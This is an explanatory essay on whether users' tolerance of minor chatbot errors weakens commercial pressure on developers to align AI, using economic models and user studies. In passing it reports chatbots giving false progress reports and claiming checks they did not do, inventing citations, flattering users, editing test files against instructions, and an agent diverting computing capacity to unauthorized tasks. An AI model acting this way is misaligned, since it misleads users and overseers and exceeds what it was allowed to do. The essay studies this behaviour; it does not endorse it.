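# Does users' tolerance of minor AI misbehavior weaken the market pressure to align AI?

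## How customers put pressure on AI developers, and how tolerance weakens it

Customers influence how AI systems behave mainly through money. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), earn much of their revenue from subscribers and from businesses that pay by use, and they lose it when those customers leave. If customers punish a system for misbehaving, its developer has a commercial reason to work on alignment, which means making the system reliably act as its users and developer intend. That reason weakens when customers tolerate the misbehavior, and alignment work then has to depend on something else, such as the developer's own standards or the law.

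People put up with a lot from AI systems. Tolerance here means continuing to use or pay for a system after noticing or suffering its failures, for whatever reason. The definition includes any reason because a user who accepts a fault and one who never noticed it look the same in a company's accounts.

### What counts as minor misbehavior

Minor misbehavior occurs when an AI system fails to act as its user or developer intends, but a single occurrence does no serious harm. For example, a student asks a chatbot for sources, and it includes a made-up journal article among the real ones. A founder pastes in a weak business plan, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. A programmer tells a coding assistant to leave the test files alone, and it edits them anyway.

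Behavioral quality is how reliably a system acts as intended, meaning that it is honest, accurate about its own work, and obedient to instructions. This is different from capability. A model that fails to solve a hard equation and reports the failure has behaved well, while one that gives a wrong solution and reports having checked it has misbehaved, however hard the equation was. The distinction is less clear for invented facts, since a model that knew more would invent less, but the misbehavior is presenting a guess as knowledge.

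When an AI agent wipes a company's records, or a chatbot encourages someone in crisis to self-harm, lawyers, journalists and regulators get involved, and the developer has more to fear than cancellations. But minor and serious misbehavior may come from the same underlying tendency. A chatbot that harmlessly flatters a user about a poem might do harm when it flatters someone who has decided to stop taking their medication.

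### Exit, voice and the workaround

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit reduces revenue directly, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn a lot from complaints, but complaining takes effort, and a customer who expects no answer will not bother. A company also has more reason to listen to a customer who could still leave.

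Hirschman argued that a firm recovers best when some of its customers are alert and others inert. The alert ones complain, and the inert ones keep paying while the firm fixes the problem. If every subscriber had quit over the first invented citation, AI developers would not have had the money to make citations better. Some tolerance is therefore useful. It becomes a problem when alert customers are too few for the firm to notice, or when they leave early and the firm stops hearing their complaints.

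Later researchers found that customers respond in more than two ways. *Extending the Hirschman Model*, a paper on consumer complaints, adds retaliation, grudge-holding and avoidance. For AI systems, the most important addition is another response, the workaround, which is something users do to live with a fault. They rephrase the question, check the answer against a search engine, paste the same instruction into every conversation, or ask a second chatbot.

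Working around a minor fault takes the user little effort and gives the developer almost no sign of a problem, because the user renews the subscription and doesn't complain. If a user asks the same thing four times before getting a usable answer, the logs show four messages, which on a crude measure of engagement looks like enthusiasm. Under a flat monthly fee, the three extra attempts use some of the developer's computing power, so the developer has at least a small reason to want to prevent them. When the customer pays by the amount of text processed, the developer gets paid for the retries.

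Flat fees also weaken the mildest form of exit, which is using a product less. A subscriber who stops trusting a chatbot with anything important but still pays brings in the same revenue and costs less to serve.

### Why the marginal user counts most

Customers do not all have the same influence on a firm. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analyzed a monopolist that sets both the price and the quality of its product. He traced the resulting market failure to the fact that prices don't reveal how much quality is worth to inframarginal consumers, the people who would buy anyway. The firm learns from its sales what marginal users want, meaning those close to leaving, but it has no comparable reason to find out what the others want.

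Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides from 2022, gives a compact version. Buyers differ by a type θ between 0 and 1. A buyer of type θ values one unit of a good of quality s at v(s; θ), and higher types value it more. If the firm serves a share q of the buyers, it serves those with θ between 1 − q and 1, and the highest price that keeps them all is v(s; 1 − q), the amount that the least keen of them will pay. Write k(s) for the cost of one unit at quality s. The firm then chooses q and s to maximize

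q × [v(s; 1 − q) − k(s)],

and it raises quality up to the point where

∂v/∂s (s; 1 − q) = k′(s).

The firm stops improving the product when the next improvement costs as much as it is worth to the marginal user. A planner acting for everyone the firm serves would instead put the average of ∂v/∂s across all those users on the left-hand side.

Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of hobbyists and lawyers as subscribers. The hobbyists are close to quitting and would pay $1 more a month for a version that never invents a source. The lawyers would stay at almost any price and would pay $15 more. The improvement costs $4 a month per subscriber. For one hobbyist and one lawyer together, it is worth $16 and costs $8, so it is worth making. But the company charges everyone the same price and would lose the hobbyists if it raised that price by more than $1, so it leaves the fault in unless it is willing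 to lose them.

Spence's argument also allows for quality that is too high. If the hobbyists would pay $5 for the improvement and the lawyers only $1, the company makes it even though it is worth $6 to a hobbyist and a lawyer together and costs $8 to provide to both. *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?* (Lambertini, 1998) restates Spence's result. For a given level of output, the monopolist supplies too little quality when the average buyer values it more than the marginal buyer does, too much when the average buyer values it less, and the right amount when they value it equally.

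The pressure on an AI developer depends on which users are close to leaving. Casual users probably care less about invented sources than professionals who rely on a chatbot daily. If casual users are the ones likely to leave, behavioral quality would stay below what users as a whole would pay for. But if a programmer is about to cancel after losing an afternoon to a false report that the tests passed, the developer has a strong reason to fix that fault.

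Ivan Vendrov's essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User* is pessimistic about customer pressure in consumer software generally. Vendrov argues that a company with a billion users works for the next user rather than the billion it has, and that this next user has almost no attention to give. In his account, neglected loyal users do leave eventually, but they are slow to abandon an app, and by then the staff responsible have moved on to better jobs. The essay is satirical and offers no data, but it makes a good point that the revenue penalty for poor quality can arrive long after the decision that caused it.

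Two features of the AI market weaken Spence's result. There are several developers, so a rival can build the careful chatbot that the lawyers want. Developers also sell different plans at different prices, so they can charge the lawyers more. But selling in tiers creates its own distortion. In the models that Lambertini reviews, a monopolist with a range of products degrades every version except the best, to keep the customers who care most about quality from choosing the cheaper ones. Lambertini's own model allows a second possibility, in which the firm does not degrade quality but prices some buyers out of the market. Tiers also work better for things a developer can easily switch on and off, such as usage limits, than for flattery, which is built into a model that several plans may share.

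### Quality that buyers cannot judge

All of this assumes that users can tell good behavior from bad. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. A shopper can judge clothes before paying and wine after drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) gave the name "credence goods" to those that buyers cannot properly judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part.

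Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identify two conditions behind the original argument. The seller has expertise that the customer lacks, and having one party do both the diagnosis and the repair is cheaper than splitting them. Under these conditions, sellers tend to prescribe more than the job requires, even in a competitive market.

Users can easily judge some parts of an AI system's output but not others. They can judge the tone of an answer at once, and they can see when a program crashes. A summary of a long contract that leaves out one clause is a credence good, because the reader wanted the summary in order to avoid reading the contract. A coding assistant that does a job and then reports on how well it did combines work and diagnosis, as a garage does. Users could check everything, but then they would gain little by delegating.

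How poorly do markets police this sort of quality? Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a high-quality or a low-quality product and did not know which. The seller found out, chose which one to provide and chose what to charge. The researchers then switched four conditions on and off, in all 16 combinations:

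- liability, under which the seller had to provide a product good enough for the buyer's need;
- verifiability, under which the seller had to charge for the product actually provided;
- reputation, which let buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, which let buyers choose among several sellers.

Liability had a large effect, while verifiability had at best a minor one and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided products that were not good enough. The paper compares these results with earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran on goods whose quality buyers can observe after purchase. In those experiments, reputation helped, and competition helped more.

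The comparison with AI has limits. The laboratory sellers shortchanged buyers on purpose, whereas most facts invented by AI are errors that the developer would like to eliminate. Chiu and Karni reach an even bleaker result, that no equilibrium in their model is free of fraud, but they built the model for workshops and clinics with waiting lines and warn against reading it as a general theory. The weakness of the usual remedies does carry over to AI, because customers can't expose bad service or switch to a better rival unless they can tell good service from bad.

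*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea directly to AI services that charge by the token. Tokens are the small chunks of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. The paper treats paid access to language models as a credence-goods market, where buyers have trouble verifying quality or quantity, and finds that providers have a significant financial incentive to exploit this. Smaller providers have less reputation to lose. The finding concerns billing rather than model behavior, but a customer who cannot verify how much text they paid for is hardly better able to verify whether the model checked its work.

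### What a departing subscriber costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the threat of losing a customer's future business keeps sellers to their promises when no court will enforce them. For a subscription, anyone can work out how much future business is at stake.

Let m be the monthly margin on one subscriber, meaning the price less the cost of serving them, and let c be monthly churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month. The company earns m this month. The subscriber is still there next month with probability 1 − c, the month after with probability (1 − c)², and so on. The sum

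m + m(1 − c) + m(1 − c)² + …

comes to m/c. If a fault raises monthly churn by d, each subscriber is worth m/(c + d) instead, and the fault costs the company

m/c − m/(c + d)

per subscriber.

Suppose a company has one million subscribers, earns a margin of $10 a month on each, and still has 40% of them as paying customers a year later. The 40% is an assumption; payment records give measured rates. It implies that about 7.35% of subscribers leave each month, since 0.9265¹² ≈ 0.40. Each subscriber is then worth about $136 ($10 ÷ 0.0735).

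| Effect of the fault on monthly churn | Value of one subscriber | Loss on one million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $136.0 | none |
| Adds 1 percentage point | $119.7 | $16.3 million |
| Adds 0.1 percentage point | $134.2 | $1.8 million |

The last two rows describe the same fault, which annoys users equally in both, but users react differently. If a repair costs $5 million, a company that considers just churn will pay for it only in the case where more users leave. Now suppose the fault wastes $1 worth of each user's time every month. If it adds a full point to churn, users lose about $12 million over their time as subscribers, and the company loses more than that. If it adds a tenth of a point, users lose about $13 million, and the company loses about a seventh as much. Tolerance therefore weakens the company's incentive to fix the fault even though users' losses are about the same.

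The company also has difficulty measuring d. The standard tool is an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. By the usual statistical rule (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5% significance level), a one-month trial needs about 11,000 subscribers in each group to detect a rise of one percentage point in churn. Detecting a rise of a tenth of a point takes about 1.1 million in each group, which is more than the company in the example has. A fault that users tolerate therefore costs the developer little and is nearly undetectable in its cancellation figures, so the developer has to rely on complaints and direct tests of the model's behavior to find it.

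The formula assumes constant churn, although new subscribers tend to leave faster than old ones. It also leaves out people who never sign up because of a bad reputation, and when a fault makes the news, they may matter more than the subscribers who cancel. The formula also obscures an opposing effect, which is that loyal customers are worth more, so a developer has more to lose from upsetting them. With annual retention of 80% instead of 40%, the same tenth of a point would cost about $28 million, because each lost subscriber would have stayed much longer. Whether that makes the developer more careful depends on whether loyal customers are also harder to upset.

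### Six reasons for staying

A small d can mean very different things. People who keep paying for a system that misbehaves may do so because:

1. the fault costs them little beside the benefit;
2. they do not notice it;
3. leaving is costly, or they forget to;
4. the rivals have the same fault;
5. they like the behavior;
6. the harm falls on somebody else.

Whether the market has failed depends on which of these is at work. A market failure here means that no company has a reason to make an improvement, even though it would be worth more to the people it affects than it would cost to make.

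Someone who saves five hours a week with a coding assistant and spends twenty minutes of that correcting it has made a sensible choice. They have seen the fault and weighed it against the benefit, so their tolerance is not a market failure. A developer who spent heavily on removing the last errors, when users would rather have a lower price or a more capable model, would be serving them worse. Spence's problem can still arise if the users who lose most from a fault are also the least likely to leave, but it arises because one price has to suit everybody, and the user's decision to stay is still sound.

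The credence-good argument applies in full to faults that users don't notice. Users cannot leave over an omission they never discovered, or complain about it. Worse, a developer that spends heavily on accuracy cannot charge more for it, because buyers cannot tell its product from a sloppier one.

Switching costs are the money, effort or history that a user would give up by moving to a rival, such as saved conversations, standing instructions, a year of habits, or a company's internal software built around one model. Some people also stay because their subscription renews automatically and they have stopped thinking about it. In both cases, the developer collects revenue from customers who would choose differently if they were choosing afresh. Companies in such a market still compete, but they tend to compete for new sign-ups, which they can win with a low price or an impressive demonstration,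 so how the system behaves months later matters less.

When every rival has the same fault, users gain nothing by switching. Hirschman described how dissatisfied customers in this situation move among equally flawed companies, each of which replaces the customers it loses with those its competitors lose, and how switching uses up energy that might have gone into complaints. This need not be a market failure. If nobody knows how to stop language models inventing facts at a bearable cost, companies aren't neglecting an available improvement. If one developer does find a way, and users can see the difference, it stands to win many customers. The market fails when the fix would come from research that competitors can copy as soon as it works, so that one company pays and all of them benefit, or when users could not tell which company had fixed the fault.

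When users like a fault, the market pressure reverses, and d in the formula becomes negative. The main candidate is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted, and experiments have tested how much people want it. If flattery lowers monthly churn by a tenth of a percentage point, the company in the example gains about $1.9 million, which it would give up by making its AI honest. If users know the praise is inflated and enjoy it anyway, that is a matter of taste. It becomes a failure when they mistake the praise for a real assessment and act on it, because they are then not getting what they think they are buying.

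The last case is the externality, a harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, which may occur even when the customer is entirely satisfied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, where the harm to victims is not included in the cost of developing the product. The report also says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. Small misbehavior can fit that description. For example, a chatbot that writes a confident but false online review for a pleased customer slightly harms the restaurant and the review's readers, who cannot respond by cancelling the customer's subscription.

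AI misbehavior can also harm businesses. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose owners give computing capacity to an autonomous AI agent but cannot directly enforce how the agent uses it, so the agent may divert some of it to an unauthorized task. When the diversion also harms other firms, investors in AI capacity do not bear all the losses, and the paper examines whether a government could then improve the outcome by curbing the investment.

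The incentives look healthier when the customer bears the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses. The AI lowers their production costs but exposes them to costs from accidents, so profit can motivate both the provider and the businesses to invest in safety. Rules that enforce a minimum level of safety raise that investment further. A business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes will press the developer about them, and it can usually afford to measure them.

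## Why daily chatbot users keep going after errors

In interviews, surveys and conversation logs from 2025 and 2026, people who caught a chatbot making mistakes mostly kept using it. Most of this research covers people who were still using a chatbot when the studies began, so it explains why people stay better than it measures how many leave. Some users had seen the errors and decided to accept them, while others never realized that an answer was wrong.

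### Gains that outweigh the errors

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025 for their paper *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. The researchers came from Google, mainly its Jigsaw unit, and the research firm Gemic. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, good or bad, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Many showed the interviewer their recent chatbot conversations. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40 of the 51 participants.

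Rhonda, an American business owner in her thirties (all the names are pseudonyms), asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors on a short deadline. It agreed, and when she checked on it, it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. Because the chatbot gave false progress reports, this was misbehavior and not just a lack of skill. Yet Rhonda told the researchers that "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore." The failed presentation mattered little to her compared with the benefits of using AI. She credited it with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult, and felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

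Sal, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investing advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. When he demanded to know how it would avoid doing this again, it replied with a fire emoji. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Beacock and colleagues explain such reactions through agency, by which they mean people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Most participants felt that chatbots had increased their agency by helping them finish tasks faster, think more clearly, handle their emotions and relationships better, or deal with institutions such as autism services. For those who felt these gains, even consequential errors did not significantly change how they used AI. In theories of trust in machines from the 1980s, people trust a machine more as it performs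 well and less when it fails. The researchers contrast this with their participants, who weighed what they gained from the chatbot against what they might lose from an error.

This best supports the explanation that users stay because the fault does them little harm compared with the benefit, which is the only one of the six reasons that involves no market failure. But the gains are only perceived, and the researchers warn that some may be illusory. Some may come from flattery. Sheilagh, a musician early in her career, said that her chatbot seemed invested in her growth and kept reminding her of her good qualities, and she thought this reassurance was why AI made her feel so capable. If the praise was inflated, then flattery, itself a kind of misbehavior, was helping her tolerate the chatbot's other faults.

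Another participant, Lila, often got stuck having a chatbot revise the same work email over and over, then berated herself for wasting time. A user who blames herself has no reason to complain to the developer or leave. Teddy, a salesman with more confidence in his own judgment, switched to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a problem, and DeepSeek solved it at once. He still used ChatGPT by default, with DeepSeek as a workaround.

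Google paid for the study and sells its own chatbot, Gemini, so the finding that people feel more capable and put up with errors is convenient for it. A bigger problem is that the main participants all had to be active daily users, which excluded anyone who had quit after an experience like Rhonda's. The study can therefore show how people who stay think about errors, but not what share of users stay. It also mostly predates agents that act on a user's files and accounts, whose mistakes can do much more harm than a wrong answer.

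### What conversation logs record

Chat logs cover far more people than interviews can, and they don't rely on users' memories of what they did. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website, sampled between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic supplied the data and ran its own analysis tool, which uses a language model to label each conversation so that researchers never read it. The Stanford team designed the labels and interpreted the results.

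They found friction in 49.7% of conversations, but this is not a rate of misbehavior because they counted anything that slowed a user's progress. In 19.4% of the conversations with friction, the user was the cause, usually because the request was too vague. The model alone was the cause in 38.6%, and in 42.0% a vague request and a misreading by the model made each other worse. Invented facts were the source in only 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. That probably understates how often Claude made things up, because inventions that users didn't notice wouldn't have slowed them down.

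Users responded actively in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, or about 39% of all conversations. Most often they repaired the problem directly, by correcting the model or supplying what it lacked (49.7%), or reworded the request (22.3%). The "active" category also includes some responses that had little to do with fixing mistakes, such as pressing the model to drop a refusal.

Users' attempts to repair errors often worked. The labeling model classified the outcome as productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the chatbot's reasoning and 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request without changing its substance worked less well. These labels are rough, because the researchers refined the instructions for each one on only ten sample conversations before testing them on a larger set. Still, the results help explain why users settle for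 a workaround instead of complaining to the company or canceling.

Only 0.8% of the conversations with friction included a restart, but this counts only users who started over within the same chat. It excludes anyone who opened a new chat, switched to a rival or gave up on chatbots altogether, so the low rate doesn't show that users are patient. The data also describe conversations rather than people, so they cannot show whether users who struggled came back later.

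Logs can also be misleading about satisfaction. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects a conversation together with the user's own account of what they wanted and whether they got it. In a two-week trial, 25 college students submitted 194 usable ChatGPT conversations. Of the conversations with at least one follow-up prompt, 30.0% failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, and successful ones averaged 3.1. Many follow-ups are presumably users trying again after a failure, so extra messages are a poor sign of enthusiasm.

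Star ratings don't solve the problem. The students gave their conversations an average of 4.19 out of 5, although 23.1% of the conversations had failed. One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4, and noted that the answers were inaccurate about a tenth of the time. Another got frustrated and fell back on simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well, which in effect meant partly giving it up.

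The students chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rates may not match those of everyday use. The researchers also counted a failure only when a student's rating or note signaled one. The figures therefore describe errors that users noticed, and they fit the pattern in the Google interviews, where people see a fault, spend some effort on it and carry on.

### Readers who expect mistakes

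News readers are a useful test because they have plenty of alternatives, many of them free. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, a study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025. The interviewees shared their screens and described what they were doing. Well over half said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, though few could describe a specific instance, and none treated this as a reason to stop using chatbots.

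These same people were harsh about news organizations. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they forgive chatbots more easily because they can tell a chatbot it is wrong and get a new version, while a faulty article stays as it is. Being able to correct a chatbot this way may not make its errors any less common.

Researchers at Northwestern University heard from 20 people who all preferred asking AI to going directly to a news publisher. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes Nick Hagar, one of the researchers: "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect." Hagar said the convenience was worth it to them for most of what they were doing. According to the Pew Research Center, about half of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

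Both interview studies support the view that users have weighed the errors and accepted them. The CNTI interviews also revealed obstacles to switching, even among people who paid nothing. Some interviewees stuck to one chatbot because they had spent time customizing it and could look up old conversations. Others had several free accounts and could easily have left any of them, but they moved between them because of usage limits rather than wrong answers.

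But distrust does keep some people away. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Countries where trust in chatbots is higher also have more people using them for news. Using a chatbot may build trust as well as result from it, but the gap suggests that interviews with regular users miss many of the people most bothered by errors. Those people may have stopped early or never started, and studies of current users can't detect the revenue developers lose as a result.

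### The cost of checking

Users who know that a chatbot makes mistakes can protect themselves by checking its answers. This shifts part of the burden of its poor behavior from the developer to them. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 89.5% of users said that checking was fully or mostly their responsibility. Only 29.9% checked regularly, while 34.6% checked sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never.

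The survey also found that 83.9% of people who used chatbots at least weekly had two or more concerns about them. This figure is a poor measure of how many people tolerate errors, because the concerns include privacy and jobs as well as accuracy, and because F-Secure sells security products and so benefits when people worry about technology. The answers about checking are more useful, though people may exaggerate how careful they are.

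When F-Secure asked what stopped people from checking AI answers, 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against, 34.4% said the answer already looked good enough, and 19.2% said checking took too long. Separately, 47.3% agreed that they don't question a response further if it sounds right. More than a third of users had asked AI to verify an answer from AI, which helps little if both answers come from the same model and share its mistakes.

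The cost of checking can make it sensible to skip it. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss if the user relies on a wrong answer, and k the cost of a check that would catch any error. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > k.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and each uncaught error wastes an hour of the user's time. The expected loss is three minutes per answer, so a two-minute check is worth doing and a five-minute check is not. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* similarly warns that double-checking can use up the time AI saves. A user who skips the five-minute check has good reason to accept some errors, even without knowing which answers contain them.

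Now suppose the developer cuts the error rate to 2%. The expected loss falls to 1.2 minutes, which is less than the two minutes a check takes, so the user stops checking. The user is better off overall, but errors that the check used to catch now go through. If the user is writing a report for other people, those readers receive a wrong statement 2% of the time, where they previously received none. Better behavior can therefore leave more errors undetected, and the user will not object because they are saving time.

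The formula also implies that people should check more when the stakes are higher. Most of the evidence here suggests that they do, though F-Secure asserts that they don't. The CNTI interviewees checked legal procedures and their rights against official sources, and otherwise checked mainly when an answer contradicted what they already believed. Shao and colleagues found that users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks, but in 13% of those with the highest stakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a representative survey of 1,000 American AI users, also found that people check selectively and that context affects when they check.

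Developers could make checking easier by showing sources or stating how confident the model is. Warren and colleagues tested such signals on 5,151 people and found small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Sources can even discourage checking. One CNTI interviewee saw no need to check an answer because it was possible to do so at any time, and participants in the Northwestern study said that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. Few clicked through to see whether the source supported the answer.

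Confidence labels might make users angrier about errors. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, a 17-year-old said that if an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong, he would be very mad and would probably not use AI again. But he was imagining the situation, and Rhonda kept using her chatbot after a similar real experience that involved repeated assurances and a deadline.

Heavy use does not seem to make people more alert either. In the F-Secure survey, 41.4% of those who used chatbots for many kinds of tasks rarely or never checked answers, compared with 25.8% of those who used them only for certain tasks. Broad use may make people complacent, or people who don't check may be more willing to use chatbots for everything. Either way, the most experienced customers may be poorly placed to warn the developer about errors.

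### Errors that nobody notices

Researchers cannot easily tell from conversation logs whether a user accepted an error or missed it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of transcripts, counts a failure as visible if the user corrects it, complains or repeats the request, and as invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it." The invisible category includes both users who missed the error and users who noticed it but let it pass, because their transcripts look the same.

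An experiment can get closer, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests whether people look past a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

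In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on a little over half the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

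| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, advice correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, advice wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence was 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. This suggests that most of them had not noticed the errors, since people who knowingly accepted them should have felt less sure.

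The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. The chatbot made the same mistakes people tend to make on their own, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. But the 79.8% matters more for market pressure, because users who would have made the same mistake on their own are no more likely to notice it when the chatbot makes it.

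In another experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave paid half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them into a lottery, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Participants therefore accepted some of the wrong advice because they were not trying hard enough or had not been warned, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even the paid group followed wrong advice more than half the time, and people using chatbots outside a laboratory are not told whether each answer is right.

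The experiment supports the explanation that users stay because they don't notice the fault, which differs from the reason Rhonda gave. Even users who think they have weighed the pros and cons can count only the errors they catch. If the user in the earlier example, whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, catches one error in five, as the unpaid participants did, they will put the error rate at about 1% and the expected loss at 36 seconds per answer. They will then skip a two-minute check that would have saved them three minutes on average. The one-in-five rate comes from trick questions and may not hold elsewhere, but users will underestimate the error rate to some degree wherever errors are hard to spot.

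Sal found the invented figure only after a long exchange, and any others he missed couldn't have affected his judgment. The CNTI interviewees who noticed a chatbot using old information, such as last year's football schedule, did so because they already knew the subject well. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know, where they are least able to spot errors.

Users' tolerance is therefore best informed for faults they can easily see, such as a missing presentation or an answer to the wrong question. These faults affect them directly, so their decision to stay is some evidence of how much the faults matter to them. It is much weaker evidence for invented facts and unnoticed omissions. The students' ratings in the MonitrLLM trial weakly suggest the same difference. Conversations in which ChatGPT misunderstood the request averaged 2.80 out of 5, while those with factual errors,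 of which there were only seven, averaged 3.57. Ojewale and colleagues attribute the higher rating to users detecting only part of the error. A developer that followed such ratings would work on misunderstandings first, even if invented facts were doing more harm.

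## How trust recovers after an AI system fails

A developer could still lose many customers over errors that users catch if each error did lasting damage to trust. Some users, such as the medical student Sal, already didn't trust the system. Research from before chatbots suggested that a few mistakes could be enough to drive the others away. Newer studies find weaker effects, and some suggest that an apology helps keep people using the system. Because apologizing takes so little effort, that could reduce a developer's reason to prevent failures.

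### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, either their own or someone else's. The forecasts were of MBA students' performance or US states' rank by airline passengers, and participants earned more if the forecaster they chose was accurate. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human make larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

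If people treated chatbots this way, minor misbehavior would be expensive for developers. But participants in these studies had to accept or reject the model's forecasts as they stood. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This fits the suggestion from the news interviews that people forgive chatbots more easily because they can correct them.

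*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors affect what people will pay for a generative AI tool. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

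Participants bid more for a tool that made fewer errors, but not much more. If the tool failed as often in their own use as they had seen it fail, each use was worth 45 cents to those who saw one failure and 25 cents to those who saw five. Cutting failures from 50% to 10% would make the tool 80% more valuable, but bids rose by only about 29%. Participants bid less than the tool was worth at every failure rate, so they weren't especially lenient, but their bids differed little between good tools and bad ones. A developer would therefore have earned little of the value it created by improving the tool. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do it well.

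### Apologies from chatbots

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested which apologies people prefer. Its 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation (a factual error). In another, it suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked problem solving and teamwork (bias). In the third, it cited an article that did not exist (a hallucination).

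Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry," the empathic one acknowledged the effect on Alice, and the explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake. The same corrected answer followed each. People preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the factual error. For the bias error they preferred the empathic apology, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, was an excuse. They had no clear favorite for the invented citation.

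The researchers also asked how participants would react if a chatbot made each mistake, and sorted their written answers into categories. A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

| Reaction | Factual error | Bias | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the error minor | 18.0% | 40.0% | – |
| Made trust depend on future performance | 11.8% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Expected to change how they use AI | 8.7% | – | 15.5% |

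The invented citation seems to have damaged trust more than the wrong reservation time did. On a separate rating scale, participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented citation. People in the conditional trust category may also be less forgiving than its name suggests, since one of them wrote that they "likely wouldn't use the chatbot again."

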